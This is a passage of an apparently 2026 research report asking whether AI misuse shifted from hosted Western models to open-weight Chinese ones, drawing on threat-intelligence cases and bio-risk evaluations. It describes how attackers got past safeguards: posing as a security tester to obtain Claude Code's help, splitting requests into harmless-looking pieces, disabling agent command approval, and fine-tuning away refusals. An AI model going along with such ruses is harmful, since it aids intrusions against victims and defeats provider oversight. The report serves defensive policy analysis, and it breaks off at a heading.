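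OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After further attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the operator. This is unusually good evidence on the fourth premise of the substitution argument, that blocked misusers switch, because a provider refused someone and banned an account, and investigators separately found what appears to be the same person using a Chinese model.

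Unit 42 infers that the refusals probably led the operator to choose the most permissive model. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. American companies restrict access from China, and the operator reached both Western tools through a middleman that made the traffic harder to trace. DeepSeek needed no middleman, was cheap and was already part of the operator's news service. It is unclear from what has been published whether OpenAI disabled the operator's account before or after the DeepSeek session in May. If it was after, the ban can't have caused the choice, although earlier refusals could have.

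### The attack on Thailand's finance ministry

Attackers also used Hermes against Thailand's Ministry of Finance, in an intrusion that began by mid to late June 2026. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, found the attackers' files on an exposed server while the intrusion was still going on. The attackers had turned off human approval for risky commands. The agent explored the network, looked for ways to gain more control over the ministry's computers and listed the contents of folders of staff records.

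The attackers had compromised several of the ministry's systems, but Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that any data had left the network, and had low to medium confidence that the attackers spoke Chinese. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the attack.

Neither account names the model behind the agent. The Zhuhai operator had combined Hermes with DeepSeek, but Hermes is among the most widely used agent programs and works with models from many developers, so its use here does not show that the model was DeepSeek. Without further evidence, this counts as an attack with an AI agent but not as documented misuse of a Chinese model.

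### TeamT5 and the Chinese state-linked groups

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company that tracks Chinese hackers, makes the broadest claim about Chinese models. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 25 August, reports the company's claim that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and for developing advanced malware. NDTV's fuller version, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, reports that TeamT5 had recently obtained scripts and logs from government-affiliated hackers, which showed them using DeepSeek throughout their operations.

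TeamT5 named three groups that have used Chinese models. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack the email system of a Taiwanese company. Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains. Teleboyi's use was routine work that older tools can also do.

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that DeepSeek was the hackers' first choice because it was fairly powerful and had very weak guardrails against hacking. He said Western models were "highly sought-after", but their guardrails took much more effort to bypass. If Li is right, these groups would have preferred Western models but settled for a less capable one because of the safeguards. That counts in favour of the safeguards, even though the groups found an alternative. The researchers also listed DeepSeek's low running cost among its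 attractions.

Bypassing Western safeguards did not always take much effort. TeamT5 found that another group, Slime22, posed as an engineer carrying out a security test to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. CyCraft, a second security company, found that a small Chinese firm that sells hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the best-known AI-assisted campaign by a Chinese state group, in which the attackers manipulated Claude into acting as their agent.

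The claim that attacks doubled is much harder to assess than the individual incidents, because the published account leaves out most of what a reader would need:

- **The baseline.** Groups adopted AI at different times, and the account doesn't specify which months TeamT5 compared.
- **The totals.** A rise from 10 attacks to 21 could be chance, while a rise from 1,000 to 2,100 could not. The account also doesn't explain whether an attack means an attempt or a successful break-in.
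- **The cause.** The groups may have had new orders or more staff. TeamT5 may also have become better at seeing attacks, particularly once it had the hackers' own logs.

To test whether AI caused the rise in attacks, researchers could compare groups that adopted it early with groups that adopted it late or not at all. If attacks by all these groups doubled over the same months, AI is probably not the main reason. Even if AI clearly contributed, Chinese models might not be responsible, because TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model and some groups also used American ones.

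Other research supports the more modest claim that these groups are using AI more. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) found AI used at more stages of the attacks it observed in the first half of the year, with China-aligned groups using it to improve attack code and build malware. This finding is consistent with TeamT5's account but doesn't measure the number of attacks.

TeamT5 had seen no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot had released the model's weights only about a month earlier, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence for that explanation. If TeamT5 is right, though, comparisons of the best open-weight model with the best closed one overstate how capable the models available to these hackers are.

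### Permissive hosts and private weights

The Zhuhai operator's agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own servers, and the operator reached Qwen through Alibaba's, so the operator never needed DeepSeek's weights. The operator's alternative to Western models was therefore a permissive host (a company that runs a model for its customers and does little to stop misuse) rather than a private copy of the model.

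Most of the other cases where anything is known about access look similar. LAMEHUG used a third-party host. AWS describes the services used in the FortiGate campaign as commercial, and Hunt.io says the same of those used in the two campaigns with Claude and DeepSeek. Neither company specifies whether DeepSeek itself or another business was hosting the DeepSeek model.

The groups that TeamT5 follows are more likely to run the weights privately, since they have state backing. The researchers also listed DeepSeek's "ability to be customized" among its attractions. This could mean retraining the model, or it could mean writing instructions and connecting tools, which hosted models also allow. The criminals who sell "dark" models may run altered weights too, but their customers would still be using a hosted service, run by the criminals.

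Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, studied records of attackers' conversations with AI tools and found one attacker who gave up on a censored model and moved to an uncensored version, which completed the task. This case is closer to the switch that the substitution argument predicts. Talos doesn't identify the model or who was running it. In most of the conversations, the attackers didn't need to switch because the first model complied once they claimed to have permission.

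The way investigators found each case affects how much the lack of private copies proves. AI companies' reports would have missed any private copy, but Unit 42, AWS and Hunt.io examined files from the attackers' machines. Those files would probably have revealed a privately run model, because a program needs a setting that specifies where to find its model. But all three got the files because attackers had carelessly left a server open. Attackers who are careful enough to hide their servers may also be more likely to run their own models, and they would rarely appear in this kind of evidence.

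Cost is a likely reason for attackers to use a host. A full run of V4 Pro in the British network test cost little more than a dollar, while the hardware to run the model costs far more. An attacker has little reason to buy that hardware as long as a host will serve the same requests.

DeepSeek could have filtered the Zhuhai operator's requests, as it did for R1, or closed the account. Neither would have been possible if the operator had run a private copy of the weights. DeepSeek may have had a reason to act, since the agent was attacking systems in China.

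If Alibaba served its closed model Qwen4-Max without safeguards, an attacker like the one in Zhuhai could use it in the same way. The Zhuhai case is therefore evidence that weak safeguards at one company can undermine strong ones at another, whether or not the weights are public.

Open weights would matter more if DeepSeek tightened its controls, because attackers could then move to another host or run a private copy. Switching would take some money or effort, and these cases don't show how many attackers would do it, because DeepSeek's own service was still available to them.

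## Did misuse move from hosted models to open weights after early 2025?

The published evidence doesn't show a large shift from hosted models to open weights. Criminals and state-backed hackers kept using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through 2025 and the first half of 2026, and many of them used Chinese models as well. However, most of this evidence comes from companies that can monitor hosted models. Almost nobody can monitor a model running on a private machine, so some of the shift could have gone unrecorded.

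### How much misuse goes unreported

Providers of hosted models can search their records for abuse, but misuse on a private machine becomes known only if the user makes a mistake, gets arrested or leaves traces in malware.

Suppose that 20% of hosted misuse ever gets reported, but only 1% of private misuse does. If a year's reports cover 100 hosted cases and 5 private ones, the real numbers are

hosted: 100 / 0.20 = 500

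private: 5 / 0.01 = 500

In this example, hosted misuse looks 20 times as common as private misuse in the reports, although the two are equally common. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, and the answer depends heavily on them. Five reports of private misuse would imply 100 cases if 5% of cases were reported, and 5,000 if only 0.1% were.

An absence of reports would also prove little. If each private case of misuse has a 1% chance of being reported, the chance that all *n* cases go unreported is 0.99ⁿ, which is still about 5% when *n* is 300.

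Trends in misuse are easier to estimate than totals. If the reporting rates for private and hosted misuse both stay the same and the ratio of private to hosted reports doubles, the ratio of actual cases has doubled too, even if nobody knows the rates. But the rates probably changed after early 2025. Google and OpenAI both use the abuse they find to improve their detection, so their reports could multiply without any growth in misuse.

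People who misuse AI can also move to an open-weight model on another company's servers. Most of those known to have misused DeepSeek and Qwen did this. The host could look for abuse, but none of the documented cases became public through a report by DeepSeek or Alibaba. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek's own service is therefore also likely to disappear from public reports.

### Six indicators and their biases

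| Indicator | What it can reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' takedown reports | What misusers ask for, and what the model refuses | They miss people who have left, and each company chooses which cases to publish |
| Mentions on criminal forums | Which models offenders discuss and recommend | People discuss models they don't use, and skilled offenders post little |
| Malware that contacts a model | Which model the attacker chose | It favours hosted models, because weights are too large to send to a victim |
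| Seized or exposed attacker machines | Settings, logs and any private copy of a model | They belong to offenders who were careless or got caught |
| Downloads of models with refusals removed | How much interest there is in such models | Most downloaders may be harmless, and one copy can serve many people |
| Self-hosted model servers left open to the internet | Which models people run privately | Owners may be honest, and careful offenders hide their servers |

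Five of the six could miss a skilled attacker who runs a private model carefully. The download count would include the attacker but wouldn't distinguish them from a hobbyist.

Investigators often can't identify the model even when they are sure that an attacker used one. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped, partly because the attack code included tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, but it could have been another hosted model or an open-weight one.

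In other cases, the attack tools themselves don't reveal that AI was used. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that one developer took less than a week to produce more than 88,000 lines of code for VoidLink, a sophisticated set of tools for attacking Linux systems. To investigators, it had looked like months of work by a team. They learned that the developer had used TRAE, a commercial programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, only because the developer exposed the project's files.

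All the operations in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) were discovered through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI providers. Check Point warns that such evidence leaves out attackers who make no such mistakes, or who use stolen accounts or self-hosted models.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

To measure the effect of R1, researchers would need a stable denominator, such as all the attackers whom one team investigated each year using the same methods. A raw count of AI-assisted attacks can rise because there are more attacks, more investigators or better ways of recognising AI. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, an American security company, found 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. This suggests growth, but CrowdStrike doesn't break the attacks down by model. The figure also appears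 to count all attacks by groups that use AI, even those in which AI may have played no part.

Researchers would also need to separate migration from overall growth. Suppose 900 offenders used hosted Western models in 2024 and 100 used open-weight ones, and by 2026 those numbers were 1,800 and 600. The open-weight share would have risen from 10% to 25%, but this could have happened without anyone switching, if 900 newcomers chose hosted models and 500 chose open-weight ones. The totals would be the same if 400 offenders switched from hosted to open-weight models, 1,300 newcomers chose hosted models and 100 chose open-weight ones. Researchers could tell these cases apart only with data that follow the same offenders over time.

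A comparison group could help isolate R1's effect from the general popularity of open models. Phishing is a natural choice because it didn't need R1's reasoning. Suppose the share of offenders using open weights rose 15 points in work on software flaws, from 5% to 20%, and 10 points in phishing, from 20% to 30%. R1 might then account for about 5 points of the rise in work on software flaws, assuming the two shares would otherwise have risen by the same amount.

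Events after January 2025 make even a well-designed comparison hard to interpret. Stronger open models appeared every few months, so no stable period followed R1 to compare with the one before it. New coding agents such as Claude Code also gave attackers a new reason to keep using hosted models.

Western companies also tightened their safeguards. Check Point Research found that when forum users asked how to jailbreak Claude in early 2026, others told them that easy public prompts no longer worked and that accounts eventually got banned. If offenders moved to open models after that, the cause could be better open models or stricter hosted ones. If stricter hosted models were the cause, that would mean hosted safeguards were blocking people.

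None of the counts that follow meets all these conditions.

### Forum talk and forum experience

CrowdStrike found that forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other AI model during 2025. Gemini came second, followed by Grok, DeepSeek and Claude, Cyber Daily reported.

This ranking is weak evidence about crime. CrowdStrike refers on its website to "criminal forums", but according to the full report, the posts came from both criminal and non-criminal users. CrowdStrike attributes ChatGPT's lead mainly to its general popularity, and notes that people use "ChatGPT" to mean language models in general. Mentions rose mostly when a company released a model, a service broke down or users complained about performance. Grok's biggest jump came after it produced racist and antisemitic content. The count also covers only 2025, so it can't show whether DeepSeek took attention away from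 ChatGPT.

Forum users' reports of their own attempts are more informative. In early 2026, Check Point Research found criminals at every skill level exploring self-hosted models to avoid moderation, bans and surveillance. Their results were poor. Forum users estimated that a useful set-up would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train, and admitted that the models "hallucinate a lot". A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Most of the practical advice on the forums covered how to get more out of commercial models.

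The makers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool, found similar evidence when they compared how well different models wrote attack code. Leading hosted models consistently produced code that compiled, at a cost of about $0.03 per flaw, while code from locally run models was "often broken".

These comparisons are weak evidence about the strongest Chinese models. One of the models that criminals had installed, WizardLM-33B, has about a twentieth as many parameters as R1. The forum users found that a model small enough for them to run wasn't good enough, which doesn't show that larger open-weight models would also fall short. Lawfare argued that a hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now achieve the same automation with Qwen 3.6 on local hardware. That may be right for routine hacking, but it doesn't show that hackers have switched to open weights.

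By July 2026, Check Point's view had changed little. Its *AI Security Report 2026* describes abuse of commercial models as attackers' most common approach and self-hosting as "more aspirational than practical". Most attackers who had tried self-hosting went back to hosted services. The market for models sold to criminals had also shrunk, after buyers found the models technically weak and a breach at WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers.

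The same publication contains the best evidence that some ordinary criminals prefer Chinese models. In messages that Check Point analysed, members of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026, favoured DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen because these models were less restricted. One member recommended a version of Qwen 3.5 "with all barriers removed". But when the group considered running a model locally on stolen data, its members admitted they didn't know how. They were comparing commercial services to find the one with the weakest safeguards.

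Flashpoint, another security company, came to a different conclusion. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts over 22 million posts linking AI to crime in the first half of 2026, and describes a "profound operational shift" in which individual offenders increasingly run automated tools locally and rely less on public underground networks. If this shift is real, forum counts would miss the offenders who had moved to local tools, because they would have less reason to post.

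Flashpoint's wording makes it unclear how many of these people run a model privately. An automated tool can run on an attacker's machine and still send its requests to a hosted model, as the agent in the Zhuhai case did. Check Point and Flashpoint could both be right if criminals run more of their own software but still use hosted models.

### Uncensored models and services for sale

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for uncensored models, which are open-weight models that answer harmful requests, among the huge number of models on Hugging Face. They did this by tracing how models are related. People make new models by retraining, merging or compressing old ones, so researchers can start from a known uncensored model and find its descendants. They can also link models that were trained on the same harmful data.

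Lin and colleagues describe the scale and use of these models as alarming. They also found criminals on underground forums sharing scripts and techniques for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal models. This is good evidence for the third premise of the substitution argument, since the models are available and at least some criminals know how to use them. It is weaker evidence that misuse moved from hosted models to open weights. People may download these models for purposes unrelated to crime, since they can write erotic and violent material as well as malware. A criminal who builds a cheap alternative to WormGPT is switching from one criminal tool to another, and may never have used a hosted Western model.

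Sellers can exaggerate their use of private models too. Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit sold on underground forums, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that it ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts involved. The makers of Xanthorox could have used open weights, as their advert implied, but they found it worthwhile to build on jailbroken commercial models. Google doesn't list every model behind the product, so an open-weight one could have been among them.

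Buyers of such a service can't easily tell what they are using, so forum adverts are an unreliable measure of open-weight use. In *AI in the underground*, the security company Sophos collected adverts for AI-enabled criminal tools, several of them open source, but did not validate the sellers' claims.

EvilTokens, a phishing service, does use open weights, but only for part of its work. Check Point Research describes how it processes stolen email:

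1. A small Llama model reads up to 5,000 emails and picks out account numbers, payments and deadlines.
2. A larger Llama model combines this information and drafts a fraudulent message in the victim's style.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini translates stolen emails for criminals who can't read them.

Both Llama models run on the servers of Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models. Check Point infers that EvilTokens sends its riskiest requests there because OpenAI monitors its models more closely, while a translation request looks innocent. The criminals substituted open-weight models for one task, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had some effect on their choices. But the case doesn't show that the Chinese releases changed anything, because the Llama models come from Meta and an open-weight model was already good enough for phishing before R1.

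### Malware that contacts a model

Most of the known malware that uses AI while running contacts a hosted Western model. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Gemini to help it evade detection. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for code that downloads and runs more malware. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. LAMEHUG is an exception because it called Qwen through Hugging Face.

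Other malware uses AI tools that victims have already installed. In August 2025, an attacker planted code in Nx, a set of software development packages. The code used victims' Claude and Gemini tools to search for passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to this attack at more than 90 of its customers.

Google is well placed to find malware that contacts Gemini, so Gemini's share of these examples is probably too high. The lack of private models also has a technical explanation. The Qwen model that LAMEHUG uses has 32 billion parameters, which would take up about 16 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. A file that large would be hard to send to a victim unnoticed. Attackers could run the model on their own server instead, but that would cost money and give investigators an address to trace.

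### Misuse that stayed on hosted models

The breach of nine Mexican government agencies is one of the clearest cases of a criminal staying with hosted models. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator used Claude Code to write attacks, map networks and take control of computers. A program passed stolen data to GPT-4.1 for analysis, and the operator used the results to give Claude new tasks. According to Check Point Research, investigators recovered 1,088 of the attacker's prompts, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands. The stolen data included tax, vehicle and patient records.

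By then, anyone could download Kimi K2 Thinking or an updated R1. When Claude refused the operator's first requests, the operator got around the refusals instead of changing models.

Check Point's other major case from that spring is Bissa Scanner, an operation that broke into more than 900 systems through a flaw in web software. Its operator used Claude to improve the scanning program and pick out valuable victims, and investigators found no jailbreak. Claude apparently helped because the requests looked like ordinary programming.

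In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code to carry out espionage attacks, which fits the same pattern. Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring but published no technical indicators that others could check. Check Point notes that independent researchers disputed the account for that reason. The Mexican case is stronger evidence of what such attacks can achieve, because investigators recovered the files from the attacker's servers.

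Ordinary fraud also continued on hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write adverts, translate messages and produce daily reports on the victims. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models conducted some of the conversations. OpenAI says the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though it based this estimate on what the scammers typed.

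Attackers who lose an account can often get another. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a Chinese state-linked group, UNC6201, trying to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts. Another, UNC5673, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Criminals also steal access, as the operator of Bissa Scanner did by collecting access keys for several AI companies. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* mentions a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes.

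This trade in accounts weakens the case for hosted safeguards, because a ban may not stop a determined attacker. It also weakens the fourth premise of the substitution argument. People who could use open-weight models are working to get access to hosted ones, so they presumably don't regard the two as equally good.

### What people did after a refusal

The fourth premise holds that blocked misusers switch to open weights. In a few cases, investigators know both that a hosted model refused someone and what that person did afterwards:

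| Who | What the model refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the Mexican breach | Claude refused requests for hacking | The operator got around the refusal and kept using Claude |
| Russian-speaking malware developer, 2025 | ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests | The developer asked ChatGPT for harmless-looking pieces of code, and probably assembled them elsewhere |
| UNC795, a Chinese hacking group | Gemini refused requests that broke Google's rules | The group used Gemini several days a week for other work, until Google disabled its accounts |
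| User linked to Chinese law enforcement, October 2025 | ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |
| Operator in Zhuhai, 2026 | OpenAI's safeguards refused requests | The operator used DeepSeek, but the order of events is unclear |

Three of the five stayed with the model that had refused them, and the other two may have switched. We can't calculate a rate from these numbers, because providers can see what people do if they stay but usually not what they do after they leave.

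The law-enforcement case comes closest to an observed substitution. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a report on a campaign with much the same structure. OpenAI then found matching posts online that its models didn't appear to have written.

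Other reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit described a much larger operation, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. This is the clearest account of people running Chinese models on their own machines for misuse, but OpenAI saw only the user's description and had no access to the machines.

It is still not certain that an open-weight model replaced ChatGPT. The user had already drafted the plan, and the staff could have finished it without AI. The operation also had reasons to use Chinese models regardless of ChatGPT's refusal, since OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China and a police unit would want to keep its work private. The refusal may have prevented little harm, but the campaign also had little effect. Most of the posts OpenAI found received no reaction, and the videos had fewer than ten views each.

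Some such operations used American models instead of Chinese ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about American data centres and tariffs. They had to disguise their location to use it. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American model. Its report of these two exceptions is more credible because it has little reason to play down the use of Chinese models in Chinese propaganda. It competes with DeepSeek and Alibaba and presents its work as a defence of "democratic AI".

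### Migration, several models or growth everywhere

If attackers moved to open-weight models, misuse of hosted models should have fallen where open models had caught up. General growth would increase misuse of both hosted and open models. If attackers were combining models, a single operation should show traces of several. All three could be happening at once.

**Chinese state-linked groups** mostly fit the second pattern. Google caught several of them using Gemini, and UNC5673 was pooling accounts from three American companies. TeamT5 found DeepSeek throughout the hackers' logs it obtained. Google's evidence comes from groups that use Gemini, while TeamT5's comes from groups that attack Taiwan. The simplest explanation is that these groups use DeepSeek for much of their routine work and go to some trouble to get Western models for the rest.

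Direct evidence of such mixing goes back to 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a Chinese-speaking group wrote phishing emails and malware with ChatGPT, and also asked it how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group used DeepSeek this way. OpenAI also found that misusers in general were increasingly using more than one model, but gave no figures.

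Some tasks probably moved to open-weight models. The Takaichi campaign and TeamT5's account both suggest that strict safeguards push state-backed groups towards Chinese models for work that Western models refuse. Since these groups can afford to run private copies, much more work could have moved than investigators have seen.

**Ordinary criminals** seem to have stayed mainly on hosted services, and their use of AI has grown. Check Point's forum evidence, the Cambodian scams and Xanthorox all support this. Punk Spider, which CrowdStrike calls the most active large-scale ransomware group of 2025, used scripts from Gemini to steal passwords from backup systems, and probably used scripts from DeepSeek to shut down databases and destroy evidence.

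When these criminals chose Chinese models, as The Gentlemen did, they usually wanted a hosted service with fewer restrictions, so they moved, but mostly to other hosted services. Few of them appear to run private copies, though this could change if a model that runs on cheap hardware becomes good enough.

**Lone users** are the hardest to judge. Of the three skilled ones known so far, the operator in Mexico stayed with American models, the one in Zhuhai relied on DeepSeek, and VoidLink's developer used a commercial tool from ByteDance. Three people are too few to suggest a trend, and all three were found because they had exposed their files.

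There is even less evidence about people with no connection to hacking, such as those who use AI to write threats or fake documents. A small model on a laptop is good enough for this, they have no reason to post on criminal forums, and no company would investigate their computers. A large share of such misuse could have moved to open weights without appearing in the published data.

The evidence therefore shows that misuse of hosted models did not collapse, but many people whom nobody was monitoring could still have moved to open weights.

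### Data that could settle the question

OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That total can't show a trend, because OpenAI doesn't say how many networks it looked for or how many it found but left out of its reports. Providers could instead publish monthly counts of misuse by type, using fixed definitions, along with the number of active accounts and any changes in their detection methods.

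Providers could also publish data on what people do after a refusal. A provider can see whether someone rephrases the request, splits it into pieces, opens another account or stops. It can't see where people go after they stop, but a high rate of repeated attempts would show that many blocked people preferred to stay with the hosted model. If that rate fell each time a stronger open-weight model appeared, and fell most for tasks the new model did well, that would be good evidence that misuse was moving to open weights.

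Companies that host open-weight models have much of the missing information. Hugging Face, Groq, DeepSeek and Alibaba could report abuse of each model in the same categories that OpenAI and Google use. For every AI-assisted attack, security companies could record which model the attacker used, who ran it and how the company found out. They would also need to publish the number of attacks for which they couldn't identify the model or who ran it, since leaving these out would make hosted models' share of misuse look larger than it is.

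Providers and security companies could also estimate how much hosted misuse goes undetected. If investigators found 50 attackers on exposed servers whose logs showed that they used Claude, and Anthropic had already flagged 10 of them, Anthropic's detection rate for this group would be 20%. The Zhuhai operator would count as detected by OpenAI, which had already disabled what appears to be the same person's account. Attackers who leave their servers exposed are probably careless in other ways too, so the estimate would be too high for attackers in general.

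No similar check exists for private models, because no provider has a list to compare. The nearest substitute would be for police to search every computer they seize in cybercrime cases for model weights, whether or not they suspect the owner used AI. Repeating this each year would show whether private use was growing among people who get arrested.

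## Is the answer different for biological and chemical weapons?

The answer is partly different. Hosted safeguards probably do little to stop novices from getting the help with known biological weapons that AI models could give in 2025, because open-weight models have since reached about the same general ability. They protect more against skilled groups that want to develop something new, since the newest closed models seem to offer the most help there. Both judgements rest on model tests and volunteer trials, because attacks are too rare to learn much from counting them.

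### Why a lack of attacks proves little

Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties, as Anthropic notes in a February 2026 risk report. The company still treats biological weapons as a priority because one successful attack could start a pandemic. It cites an estimate that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. If AI raised the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would rise by 10,000 deaths a year.

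Nobody could detect such an increase from records of attacks. Suppose that serious attacks happen once every 20 years on average, and that open-weight models doubled the rate to once every 10 years. The chance of seeing no attack in the two years after R1 would be

without the increase: e^(−2/20) ≈ 90%

with the increase: e^(−2/10) ≈ 82%

Two quiet years are likely in both cases, so they hardly help to tell the cases apart.

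The fourth premise of the substitution argument, that blocked misusers switch, also has different implications for biological and chemical weapons. A safeguard prevents a lot of phishing if it stops nine out of ten gangs, but stopping the same share of would-be bioterrorists helps much less if the one who gets through is the only one who could have succeeded.

Chemical weapons are a somewhat different problem. Anthropic expects that an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. The trials described below all concern biology, so they provide little evidence about how much AI helps with chemical weapons.

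Some people may already be trying to use AI for biological weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, of researchers using Claude for biology that could aid weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". These researchers used an American hosted model when they could have downloaded a Chinese one, but Anthropic has no way of seeing anyone who downloaded one instead.

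### Amodei's remark about R1

The best-known claim about R1 and biological weapons came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk published on 5 February 2025 (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

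"Worst" here describes the model's willingness to answer. In the same reply, Amodei said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way, but that they might become so later that year or the next.

Amodei gave no scores and did not name the other models or say how many questions Anthropic had asked. He also did not say whether the testers had used a jailbreak, whether they had run the weights or DeepSeek's own service, or whether experts had checked the answers. The remark supports the second premise, that R1's safeguards were weak, and agrees with Enkrypt AI's early test, but it is not evidence that R1 could help anyone make a weapon. Amodei also had a stake in the subject, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

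Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's power matters most for security, and that the difference between open and closed models is in some ways "overblown". On that view, a weak model is harmless even if it never refuses, and the risk from open-weight models depends mainly on what they can do.

### What open-weight models can do in biology

OpenAI studied this in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the part of an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They proceeded in three steps:

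1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general abilities stayed about the same.
2. They trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser.
3. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, and with three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but often only by a little. Kimi K2 was comparable on practical know-how that textbooks leave out, R1-0528 was slightly behind on questions about laboratory protocols, and all three Chinese models were within the margin of error on long written answers. The altered model had a clear lead on a new troubleshooting test. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes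 in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, ran further tests with OpenAI. The altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included.

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the Chinese models, and they acknowledge that their results therefore understate what an attacker could get from the Chinese ones. A group with the same skills and budget could have retrained Kimi K2 instead.

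OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model did not reach "High", OpenAI's label for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The open-weight models it tested for comparison were Chinese, so this applies the substitution argument to publishing weights, with Chinese releases as part of the baseline for an American one.

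All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. We can roughly judge the newer ones by when they passed the level of ability that worried Western companies. The *International AI Safety Report* records that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. Anthropic did so for Opus 4 that May, and has since required the same safeguards for all its models of similar or greater general ability.

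CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which came out three months after Opus 4. If Anthropic had made V4 Pro, the company's own rule would probably have required the stronger safeguards.

This reasoning depends on how well a model's general ability predicts its ability in biology. FAR.AI found that V4 Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology under a jailbreak, which is some direct evidence, but CAISI didn't check whether GLM-5.2's biology answers were right.

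Developers could try to limit this ability by filtering their training data. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more heavily and got better results. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* reports that their filtered models still did worse than unfiltered ones after retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But the filtered models could use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

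### How much AI helps a novice

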